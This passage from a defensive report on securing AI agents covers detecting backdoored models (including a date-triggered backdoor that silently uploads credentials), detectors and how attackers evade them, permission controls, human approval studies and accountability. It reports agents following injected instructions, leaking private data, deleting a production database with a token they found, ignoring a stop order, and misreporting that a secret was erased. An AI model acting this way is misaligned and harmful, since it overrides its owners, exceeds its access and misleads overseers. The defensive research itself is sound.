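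The last step also has to measure a particular kind of change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. They suggest that others could be added, but they did not test one for unexpected tool calls, which the retailer would need. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss some types of backdoor entirely.

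Published detection rates may not hold for other developers' models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their poisoned models, both did worse than their developers had reported. One found only four of 12 poisoned copies of a small Microsoft model, even though it was given the behaviour to look for.

### A backdoor in tool calls

SilentCall, the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues built, is closer to the retailer's problem. They used a language model to write about 9,000 software-engineering conversations in which an assistant ran commands. They made two training examples from each conversation, a clean one with a date before 2026 and a poisoned one with a 2026 date and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. Everything else stayed the same, so the assistant's reply never mentioned the upload.

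The researchers trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters on these examples. The agents issued the malicious command on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was in 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it was earlier. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The base model, which had not had this training, mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result, so the training caused the omission. The agents nearly always issued the correct command alongside the malicious one, so they still completed the user's task.

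Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents averaged within about half a point of the original model across 18 benchmarks. The smaller agents scored about six points lower, which a buyer could easily attribute to ordinary fine-tuning.

The attack needed more poisoned data than the shopping backdoor did. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, it never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, but often did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not prevent the attack. The shopping agents may have needed less poisoned data because their trigger was a distinctive notice, while SilentCall's agents had to tell one year from another. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also ran the command without the trigger, so an attacker cannot simply add more poisoned data.

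Three kinds of check detected SilentCall. The easiest for a contractor is to run the agent at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. Clean agents never did so in 12,000 trials. If trials are independent, 200 of them would catch a 2.1% rate almost every time:

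1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The researchers knew the malicious command and searched for that exact text. A contractor would have to look for any call that the request did not justify, and very random settings could make a clean agent produce strange calls too. Nobody has measured how well the check works under those conditions.

A model repository could instead compare how far fine-tuning moved a model's weights with how far it moved a clean model's. By the researchers' measure, the weights of poisoned models moved 2.2 times as far as those of clean models at the smaller size and 1.5 times as far at the larger. But this requires training a clean model with the same recipe, on the same data without the poison. An outsider rarely has that data, and a dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe.

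The third check needs only the agent's tool calls. A small classifier examines each call before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test on 10,007 calls, the check caught every malicious one, wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones and added about half a second per call on average. All the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test doesn't show whether the check would catch other malicious commands.

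During acceptance tests, a monitor like this can catch a backdoor only if the tests trigger it. The contractor should therefore repeat the tests under conditions that might do so, such as next year's date, a different region or another type of customer account. Changing the date takes almost no effort and would have exposed SilentCall.

### Comparing a model with a trusted relative

A contractor that downloads a modified model can often get the original too, and comparing the two may reveal what the modification added.

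Haselhorst and colleagues compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts did not contain the trigger, so the clean model learned to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then scored new prompts by how much the two models still differed:

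*d*(*x*) = Σ over layers *l* of [ 1 − cos(*h*_clean,*l*(*x*), *h*_suspect,*l*(*x*)) ]

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the network for prompt *x*. On all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored far above normal. An auditor would not have those prompts, but related ones sometimes scored high too. One backdoor's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, so an auditor could work out the trigger from them.

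The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the search easier. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts to find. The search also only ranks groups of prompts, which doesn't show whether a model has a trigger. The test used 518 groups, so about 26 would be in the top 5% even for a clean model.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and broke the result into simpler components. The best component was active only when the trigger was present, but it was active in just 25% of those cases. No component could have scored higher, because Kumar counted each as active only on its top 5% of samples (125 of 2,500), and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limit is that Kumar chose the best component using the trigger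 labels, which an auditor would not have.

A check can also read the weights without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's response to each token *k* in its vocabulary:

*s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / σ(*k*)

Δ*W* is the change in a set of weights, and *x*(*k*) is the original model's internal representation of the token. μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of *s* for clean fine-tuned models. Without correcting for these, the ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same original model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose.

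In two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to keep its trigger's score low. The method failed on both triggers tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar countermeasure against their own method, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Activations may therefore be harder to disguise than weights, but the second result comes from a single backdoor.

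Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose score for separating clean from poisoned models fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did and only needed to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

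| Check | What the tester needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files and a measure of the bad behaviour | Found 41 of 47 poisoned models |
| High temperature (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The model, control of its settings and a way to recognise bad calls | Stray payloads in 2.1% to 4.1% of trials |
| Weight movement (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The original model, the training recipe and clean training data | Poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
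| Tool-call monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's tool calls | Caught every copy of one payload |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Model files and a related clean model | Trigger prompts stood out in eight of eight models |
| Activation differences (Kumar) | The original and fine-tuned models, and known trigger prompts | Clear signal in one small model |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | Model files, the original and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary cases |

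### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company runs the Microsoft scanner on every model it downloads. No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20.6% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.206)¹³ ≈ 0.05

By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

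Nobody knows how many downloadable models are poisoned, but suppose that one in 1,000 is. Among 1,000 models, the scanner would have about an 88% chance of finding the poisoned one, going by its results on fixed phrases. At the highest plausible false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 206 clean ones:

0.88 / (0.88 + 206) ≈ 0.4%

Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower, which would change the picture.

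| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 206 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 47% |

A company would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These models should resemble the ones the company uses. According to Khilar, *Watch the Weights* reported false-alarm rates of at most 1%, but Boisvert and colleagues measured far higher rates on agents.

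Each alarm from the Microsoft scanner comes with a candidate trigger. Staff can add this trigger to the start of a few dozen requests and see what the agent does, which takes much less work than investigating an alarm that comes without one.

The model's provenance also changes the calculation. Suppose an unknown account uploaded the model, its signature is missing, and the contractor estimates a one-in-ten chance that it is poisoned. Even with a 20.6% false-alarm rate, about 32% of alarms on such models would be correct. A clean scan would lower the chance of poisoning to between 1% and 2%, provided the scanner can find that type of backdoor. The contractor would do better to choose a different model.

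### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes two that Goldwasser and colleagues devised in 2022. In one, the attacker builds a signature check into the model, so the backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger it. In the other, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used to train a simple type of model, and even someone who can read all the weights cannot detect the backdoor.

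Both results assume, as most modern cryptography does, that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems. Khilar cites later work by Bogdanov and colleagues that needs no such assumption for one class of neural networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor.

In these constructions, the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko argues that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have the same protection. Here a label records whether an input counts as a trigger, and so whether the example shows the payload or a normal response. Let *S* be a set of labelled examples, Train the attacker's training procedure, and *B* a test of whether the backdoor fires. Then

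*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. If the backdoor works reliably on new inputs, this rule is accurate. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally accurate rule. If the trigger rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker's own model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested secret triggers with four language models and lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing. The attackers' models had mostly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

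The argument is of limited use before deployment, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and a buyer with a new model has none. In one experiment, Kaneko got usable labels from the poisoned model itself, but only by searching for inputs that produced a response already known to be malicious. Also, the theorem is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

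How far Kaneko's result applies also depends on who the attacker is. A dishonest trace supplier can only alter examples, so the result covers the simplest forms of that attack, though not examples designed around a secret key. It does not cover a malicious publisher, who can edit the weights directly. The contractor's choice of publisher therefore matters more than any scan it could run afterwards.

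### What a buyer of a closed model can check

Many companies use closed models, which run only on the provider's servers. Buyers can't download a doctored copy by mistake, but poisoned web text, bad fine-tuning data or dishonest staff could still compromise the model. Buyers also can't hash the model, read its weights or compare its activations, and Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on models available only through a provider's interface.

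The retailer can still test the model's behaviour in its own harness, connecting every tool to dummy accounts and recording every call. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can also depend on the agent's permissions or on several turns of conversation. The retailer could vary the date, the customer's region and the available tools, and raise the temperature if the provider allows it. If the provider offers a fixed version, the retailer should choose it so that the model doesn't change after passing the tests, and should repeat the tests before each upgrade.

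The provider has to supply the rest of the evidence. The retailer should ask it to show:

- which sources its training data came from, and how it handles web comments;
- who supplied the fine-tuning examples and human ratings, and how it screened them;
- the results of backdoor tests on the finished model, with the number of clean models behind any false-alarm rate;
- who can change the weights, and what record each change leaves;
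- a signed hash of the version it serves, and notice before that version changes.

The retailer cannot check the hash itself, but the hash commits the provider to one file, which an outside auditor with access could later examine. An auditor's report on that file would be stronger evidence than the provider's assurance. If the provider offers neither test results nor an audit, the retailer should treat the model as unchecked, even if it performed well in the trial.

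## Limiting the damage a compromised agent can do

Checking the data and the model lowers the chance that the retailer's agent has a backdoor, but no check can rule one out. The retailer should therefore decide in advance how much the agent could lose, leak or delete if it went wrong. These limits work the same way against poisoned training data, an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake, as long as something other than the model enforces them. An instruction in the prompt is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

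### What the government guidance recommends

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs;
- design and configuration: the organisation sets the agent up insecurely;
- behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it;
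- structure: a failure spreads between connected agents and tools;
- accountability: nobody can establish what caused an action or who should answer for it.

In the main example, which is hypothetical, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because a trusted agent uses its own access on behalf of someone who has none. In another example, closer to the retailer's case, an attacker enters through a scheduling component in a customer-support system and eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

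The agencies recommend giving an agent the least access its task requires and checking permission again at every request. They also recommend that people approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and that system designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The table shows this kind of advice applied to the retailer.

| Control | What the retailer would do | Payload it would stop or reduce |
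|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Let the agent read only the current customer's order, and give it no tool for deleting records | Copying or deleting the customer database |
| Short-lived credentials | Issue a new credential for each refund, valid for one order and a few minutes | Reusing a stolen credential |
| Sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) | Keep any code the agent runs away from other files and systems | Installing malware or deleting company files |
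| Permitted network destinations | Allow requests only to its own couriers | Sending an address to an attacker's server |
| Spending and rate limits | Cap the size and hourly number of refunds | Draining money quickly |
| Reversible actions | Hold refunds for a day and keep deleted records recoverable | Any refund or deletion that staff notice in time |
| Human approval | Have staff decide on large refunds | A single large payment |

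### What a refund attack could cost

Suppose a backdoor makes the agent pay unearned refunds as fast as it can. The most the retailer can lose is:

maximum loss = refund cap × refunds per hour × hours until someone notices

| Refund cap | Refunds per hour | Hours until noticed | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 | 6 | $60,000 |
| $200 | 20 | 6 | $24,000 |
| $50 | 50 | 6 | $15,000 |
| $200 | 50 | 1 | $10,000 |
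| $50 | 20 | 1 | $1,000 |

Noticing a compromise sooner is the most valuable change here, and it doesn't inconvenience honest customers. The payment system should enforce the other two limits on all copies of the agent combined. Otherwise, an attacker who reached ten copies would get ten times the hourly allowance.

The calculation assumes that the attacker acts quickly. Two unearned $50 refunds an hour would stay far below the limit but would cost $72,000 if nobody noticed for 30 days, more than the fast attack. Comparing refunds with returned goods every week would cut that loss to $16,800. The payment system could also refuse a second refund on the same order, or any refund larger than the price paid.

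A low hourly limit would affect honest customers too. If one in ten of the agent's 5,000 daily conversations ended in a refund, it would issue about 500 refunds a day, but a limit of 20 an hour allows only 480. The harness should pass requests over the limit to staff instead of refusing them, because an attacker could otherwise block genuine refunds by using up the limit.

Holding refunds for 24 hours may be a better trade-off. Customers would wait a day, but if the retailer noticed the fast attack after six hours, it could cancel the entire $60,000. The hold would not help much against the slow attack, because most of the money would have left before anyone looked.

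None of these limits would stop a data leak. An agent could send out a file of every customer's address in a single request, without issuing any refunds, and nobody could recall the file afterwards.

### Leaks through permitted channels

A list of permitted destinations would block the payload that Boisvert and colleagues tested, which sent customer details to an unfamiliar address. Data could still leak through an address the agent needs for its work.

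Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concludes in *How we contain Claude across products* that permitting an agent to contact a domain means permitting everything the agent can do there. It learned this from an outside security report about its desktop agent, which needed to contact Anthropic's servers in order to run. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential.

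The retailer has the same problem with its courier, whose website might accept messages or uploads from anyone with an account. The simplest fix is to replace the agent's general web tool with one that accepts only a tracking number. The tool would check the number against the order, build the request itself and use the retailer's courier account. The agent would have no field for entering a customer's address.

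Limiting what the agent can read matters just as much. If the order tool returns only the record of the customer in the conversation, a backdoor that is triggered in 50 conversations a day can leak at most 50 records a day. If the tool can search the whole database, the backdoor may be able to leak every record in the first conversation.

Checking where a file is being sent can also miss a leak, because it doesn't show what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. To catch the leak, the system has to record which data went into the file.

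Agents that run code need a sandbox as well as a list of servers they may contact. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a compromised agent can send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it can tamper with the system and escape the sandbox. Together, these limits would stop the web-poisoning payload that downloads a script from an attacker's server, provided that server is not on the list. The retailer's agent has no reason to run commands, so the retailer can leave that tool out.

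### Broad credentials and irreversible deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how much damage an agent can do without an attacker. *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) describes a coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token with blanket permissions that it had found in an unrelated file. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the company lost its live database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

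Nobody could have intervened in nine seconds. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, as would an expired one. If the hosting provider had kept deleted volumes for a few days, the data could have been restored.

Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. They are less effective against a backdoor in the retailer's agent, because the agent can request a new credential for each refund. The harness should hold the credential and attach it to approved requests, so that the model never receives it and cannot leak it.

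### How tight limits need to be

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much access a helper agent inherits. Many deployers stop at the first level, but an agent permitted to use a refund tool can still refund the wrong person.

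*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated banking task to show why permission rules should check the arguments of a tool call. The user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment. The notice contains an injected instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker. Both actions use the same tool, so a rule that names only the tool can only allow both or block both.

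The researchers built 10,471 tests from 97 such tasks and asked five defences whether they would allow each call. They weighted every unneeded call *c* by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading something harmless to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or other people:

access left open = Σ *w*(*c*) over unneeded calls allowed / Σ *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls

A list of permitted tool names left 35.5% open. The table gives the results for the five defences when Claude Sonnet 5 made their decisions.

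| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded access left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the user's request | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each piece of data came from | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes rules for tools and arguments, and updates them | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
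| AC4A | A model writes rules once per task | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four differ too little in how much access they leave open to be ranked on it, but they differ much more in usefulness. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount open, yet Progent did not reduce task completion, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points, and by 46 points when a smaller model made the decisions. Deployers should therefore measure the effect on their own tasks before accepting that security has to make an agent much less useful.

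*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) was also tested against actual attacks, and reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 39.9% to 1.0% on the same set of tasks, with little effect on ordinary work. A separate program checks whether each change to the rules would allow anything new. Only 6% of changes did, so a person would rarely have to approve one. The main test used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to manipulate. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without the defence and 0.5% with it.

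These attacks were injections into unpoisoned models. The rules should also work against a backdoor, because they check each call regardless of what caused it, but the retailer should not let a possibly poisoned model write them. The retailer should also set the numerical limits itself, because in the banking example, Progent would have let the agent raise the rent to ten times the right amount.

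A refund agent does one narrow job, so its owner can write most of the rules by hand. A refund must go to the original payment card, match an order and stay below the cap. General assistants are harder to restrict because their tasks are not known in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares the model to every possible program at once, so there is no fixed list of what it needs.

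### Whether people read what they approve

People can be asked to approve actions that the rules cannot settle, but they may not review each request carefully. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests. That could mean that most requests were fine, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention as they received more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who approve everything blindly or switch the checks off.

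Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, using one of four approval screens. Six of the requests were deliberately unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
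| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut the errors by more than half, but decisions took about twice as long. The advantage of stating the consequence over showing a full log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew their job was to judge requests.

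People who are busy with another task are much worse at noticing that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with deliberately compromised agents. With only a standing disclaimer, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Alerts that interrupted the work raised this to 25.0%. Technical professionals did no better than others. The alerts helped most when the result was easy to check. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task.

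Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In Yan's study, 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what it was asked to do. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer requests but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mainly because they set 81% of the rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some of these actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless, so the figures probably overstate the danger.

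The retailer should therefore forbid any action the agent never needs and require approval only for cases that staff can check quickly. Reviewing all 500 daily refunds at 33 seconds each would take about 4.6 hours. If 100 of them exceeded $50, reviewing only those would take 55 minutes. The approval screen should show the order, the price paid and whether the goods came back. Staff would still miss some bad refunds, so the payment system should cap large refunds too.

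### Whether the limits defeat the purpose

The main objection is that a heavily restricted agent may not be worth having. If staff approve every refund, the agent does little more for the retailer than a cheaper form would. AC4A's agents finished only about half of their tasks, which shows that the objection can be right. Limits also take upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic's sealed desktop environment also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

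Limits can also let an agent do more without asking for permission. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it.

The case for limiting what agents can do remains strong even as models get better at resisting attacks. The software developer Simon Willison cites a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is a large improvement, but a model that resists injected instructions may still respond to a trigger that someone trained into it. The test also concerned instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and attacks can come through the user instead. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, an employee pasted in a prompt from a fake colleague's email, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts.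 Nothing about the request looked suspicious because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access in steps and narrowing it again after failures. The retailer's agent could begin by drafting refunds for staff to send. Next it could issue refunds of up to $20 itself, with a one-day hold, and later up to $50. Customers could change their addresses through an ordinary web form, so the agent would never need to see an address. That would bring the retailer closer to following the agencies' advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks.

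Months without a bad refund would justify more trust in the agent's ordinary judgement, but they would be little evidence against a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared. The retailer should therefore base each new cap on what it can afford to lose, not on the agent's record, and return to the first step whenever the model changes.

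## Finding where responsibility for an agent is unclear

Each limit on the retailer's agent depends on people as well as software. Someone has to compare refunds with returned goods every week, withdraw a credential if the figures look wrong, and tell the contractor. If nobody has that job, or two teams each think the other does, an attack can continue even though every control is working.

### How unclear responsibility helps an attacker

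Agents without an owner keep their access. Suppose the contractor built a trial version of the refund agent last spring, and the manager who ordered it has since left. The trial version still has a working credential and runs on the same model, but nobody reads its logs or includes it in the weekly check. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

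Shared accounts make it hard to tell who acted. If the agent, the support staff and a nightly script all issue refunds as "customer-support", investigators can't tell from the log whether a $180 refund came from a backdoor or a dishonest employee. Staff may also hesitate to withdraw the credential, because that would stop everyone else's work. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) reports that 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic accounts, 31% under a human user's identity and 36% under the agents' own identities. Organisations could give more than one answer. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells access controls for agents.

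The party best able to prevent poisoning may not have to pay for the resulting losses. Suppose the contractor could screen the 4,000 traces for $2,000, which would lower the chance of a $72,000 loss from slow refund fraud by five percentage points. Screening would prevent $3,600 in losses on average, more than it costs. But if the contractor had to pay only a tenth of any loss, its own average saving would be $360, and it would have no financial reason to screen.

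The retailer is in the same position as the contractor when the harm falls on its customers. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the market alone won't produce enough protection, because companies running agents pay for the safeguards while users and outsiders suffer much of the harm. This is economic reasoning rather than a measured result, and a company that fears for its reputation may spend more on safeguards than Chu's argument implies.

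Each party can also assume that another has checked the model for backdoors. The contractor trusts the publisher to have tested the model, the retailer trusts the contractor's acceptance tests, and the publisher expects whoever deploys the model to limit what it can do. Three independent checks that each caught 80% of backdoors would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³), but if every party leaves the checking to another, no backdoors are caught.

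Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe a similar problem with downloaded skills. Each skill can pass its own safety review, yet an agent that combines several may break a regulation. Whoever tests the combination pays for work that benefits everyone who uses it, so not testing is the cheapest choice for each party.

Sometimes the wrong person gets blamed for the failure. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the term "moral crumple zone" to human operators who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. A support worker who spends half a minute approving a bad refund could easily end up in that position. If the retailer blames that worker and closes the case, nobody examines the traces.

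An attacker can also route an action through several parties, so that each sees only a harmless step. In a hypothetical example from Chu, an attacker plants a remark in an outside billing system. A help-desk agent reads the remark through its refund tool, saves it to memory and later passes a summary to a separate billing agent, which trusts it. Anyone who examines either agent alone sees only routine tickets and refunds. Chu argues that attackers can design attacks to spread responsibility this way, though a real attacker might choose such a route simply because it works.

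### What the joint guidance says about accountability

In their guidance's chapter on accountability, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. Because each handles only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

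Better logging would only partly help. According to the guidance, agents can start side tasks or create further agents that their operators never see, and full logs can be too long and repetitive to search. Tools may also run outside the system the company monitors. The retailer's log could show that its agent contacted the courier's service, but not what that service did with the data.

The chapter also warns that an agent with access to reference documents may still rely on what its model learned in training, often without indicating which it used. This matters when poisoning is a possible cause. If the agent refunds a kettle under a returns rule that doesn't exist, the rule could have come from the retailer's document store or the contractor's training data, so each firm could plausibly blame the other.

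The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. The retailer can do this for its own staff, but its policy does not bind the contractor or the courier.

### When agents obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when people other than their owners give them instructions. (The review of attacks by Truong-Le and colleagues has the same main title.) They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. The agents also used email and the chat service Discord.

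Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They used no poisoned training data and mostly talked to the agents, so the study is evidence about authority and responsibility, not backdoors.

In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash told it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after repeated requests it proposed resetting its entire email set-up. It asked the researcher, not its owner, for confirmation. The reset cut off Ash's access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

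Other agents, and Ash again, did more serious things:

| What the outsider did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Claimed to need a list of emails urgently | Sent details of 124 emails, then the full text of nine unrelated ones |
| Asked for whole emails after the agent refused to give a Social Security number from one | Sent the emails with the number, bank details and medical information included |
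| Copied the owner's display name and opened a new private chat | Deleted its memory and settings files and accepted a new administrator |
| Persuaded the agent to save a link to a rulebook that the outsider could edit | Tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the chat server |
| Posed as the owner and described a fake emergency | Emailed a false accusation about a named person to its whole contact list |

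The agent had recognised that the display name was copied in the original chat, because the account's permanent ID was different. But it accepted the same name in the new chat, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. Agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to forge an email's sender and a series of hidden instructions. The researchers were looking for individual failures, so the study doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

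Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the email reset. They consider the person who requested it, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the model provider. They leave the question open, noting that psychology, philosophy and law would approach it differently.

The email case seems less puzzling than they suggest. The requester acted deliberately, and the owner and the developers could both have restricted the agent. The rulebook case is harder. Ash sent the link to a second agent without being told to, which gave the attacker a way to influence that agent too. The second agent's owner had approved nothing and might never have dealt with the attacker. If that agent had caused harm, an investigator who started with its owner would have had to trace the cause through Ash to an editable web page.

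### Blame, explanation and future duty

The rulebook case illustrates the problem of many hands, in which no single contributor is clearly the cause. In a company, the chain of command helps because a manager answers for what subordinates do. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that multi-agent systems lack this remedy. The agent assigning the work has authority over the others but sees little of their reasoning, while the agent doing the work controls the action but lacks the wider context.

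The same thing happens between firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody has a complete view of the risks, because control and knowledge are spread among those who build, deploy and operate an agent. Many of the tools agents use also come from outside suppliers, which the main categories of the EU's AI Act don't cover.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap, which *AUDITA* lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The culpability gap concerns blame. The two accountability gaps concern explanation, either between the people involved or to the public and its institutions. The active responsibility gap arises when people don't know about their duty to prevent future harm or lack the means to carry it out.

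Even if the retailer never learns who is to blame for the $180 refund, it can decide now who must prevent another, and keeping better records does not settle that. *AUDITA* intends its evidence to address the gaps in culpability and public accountability, so the other two gaps need other solutions.

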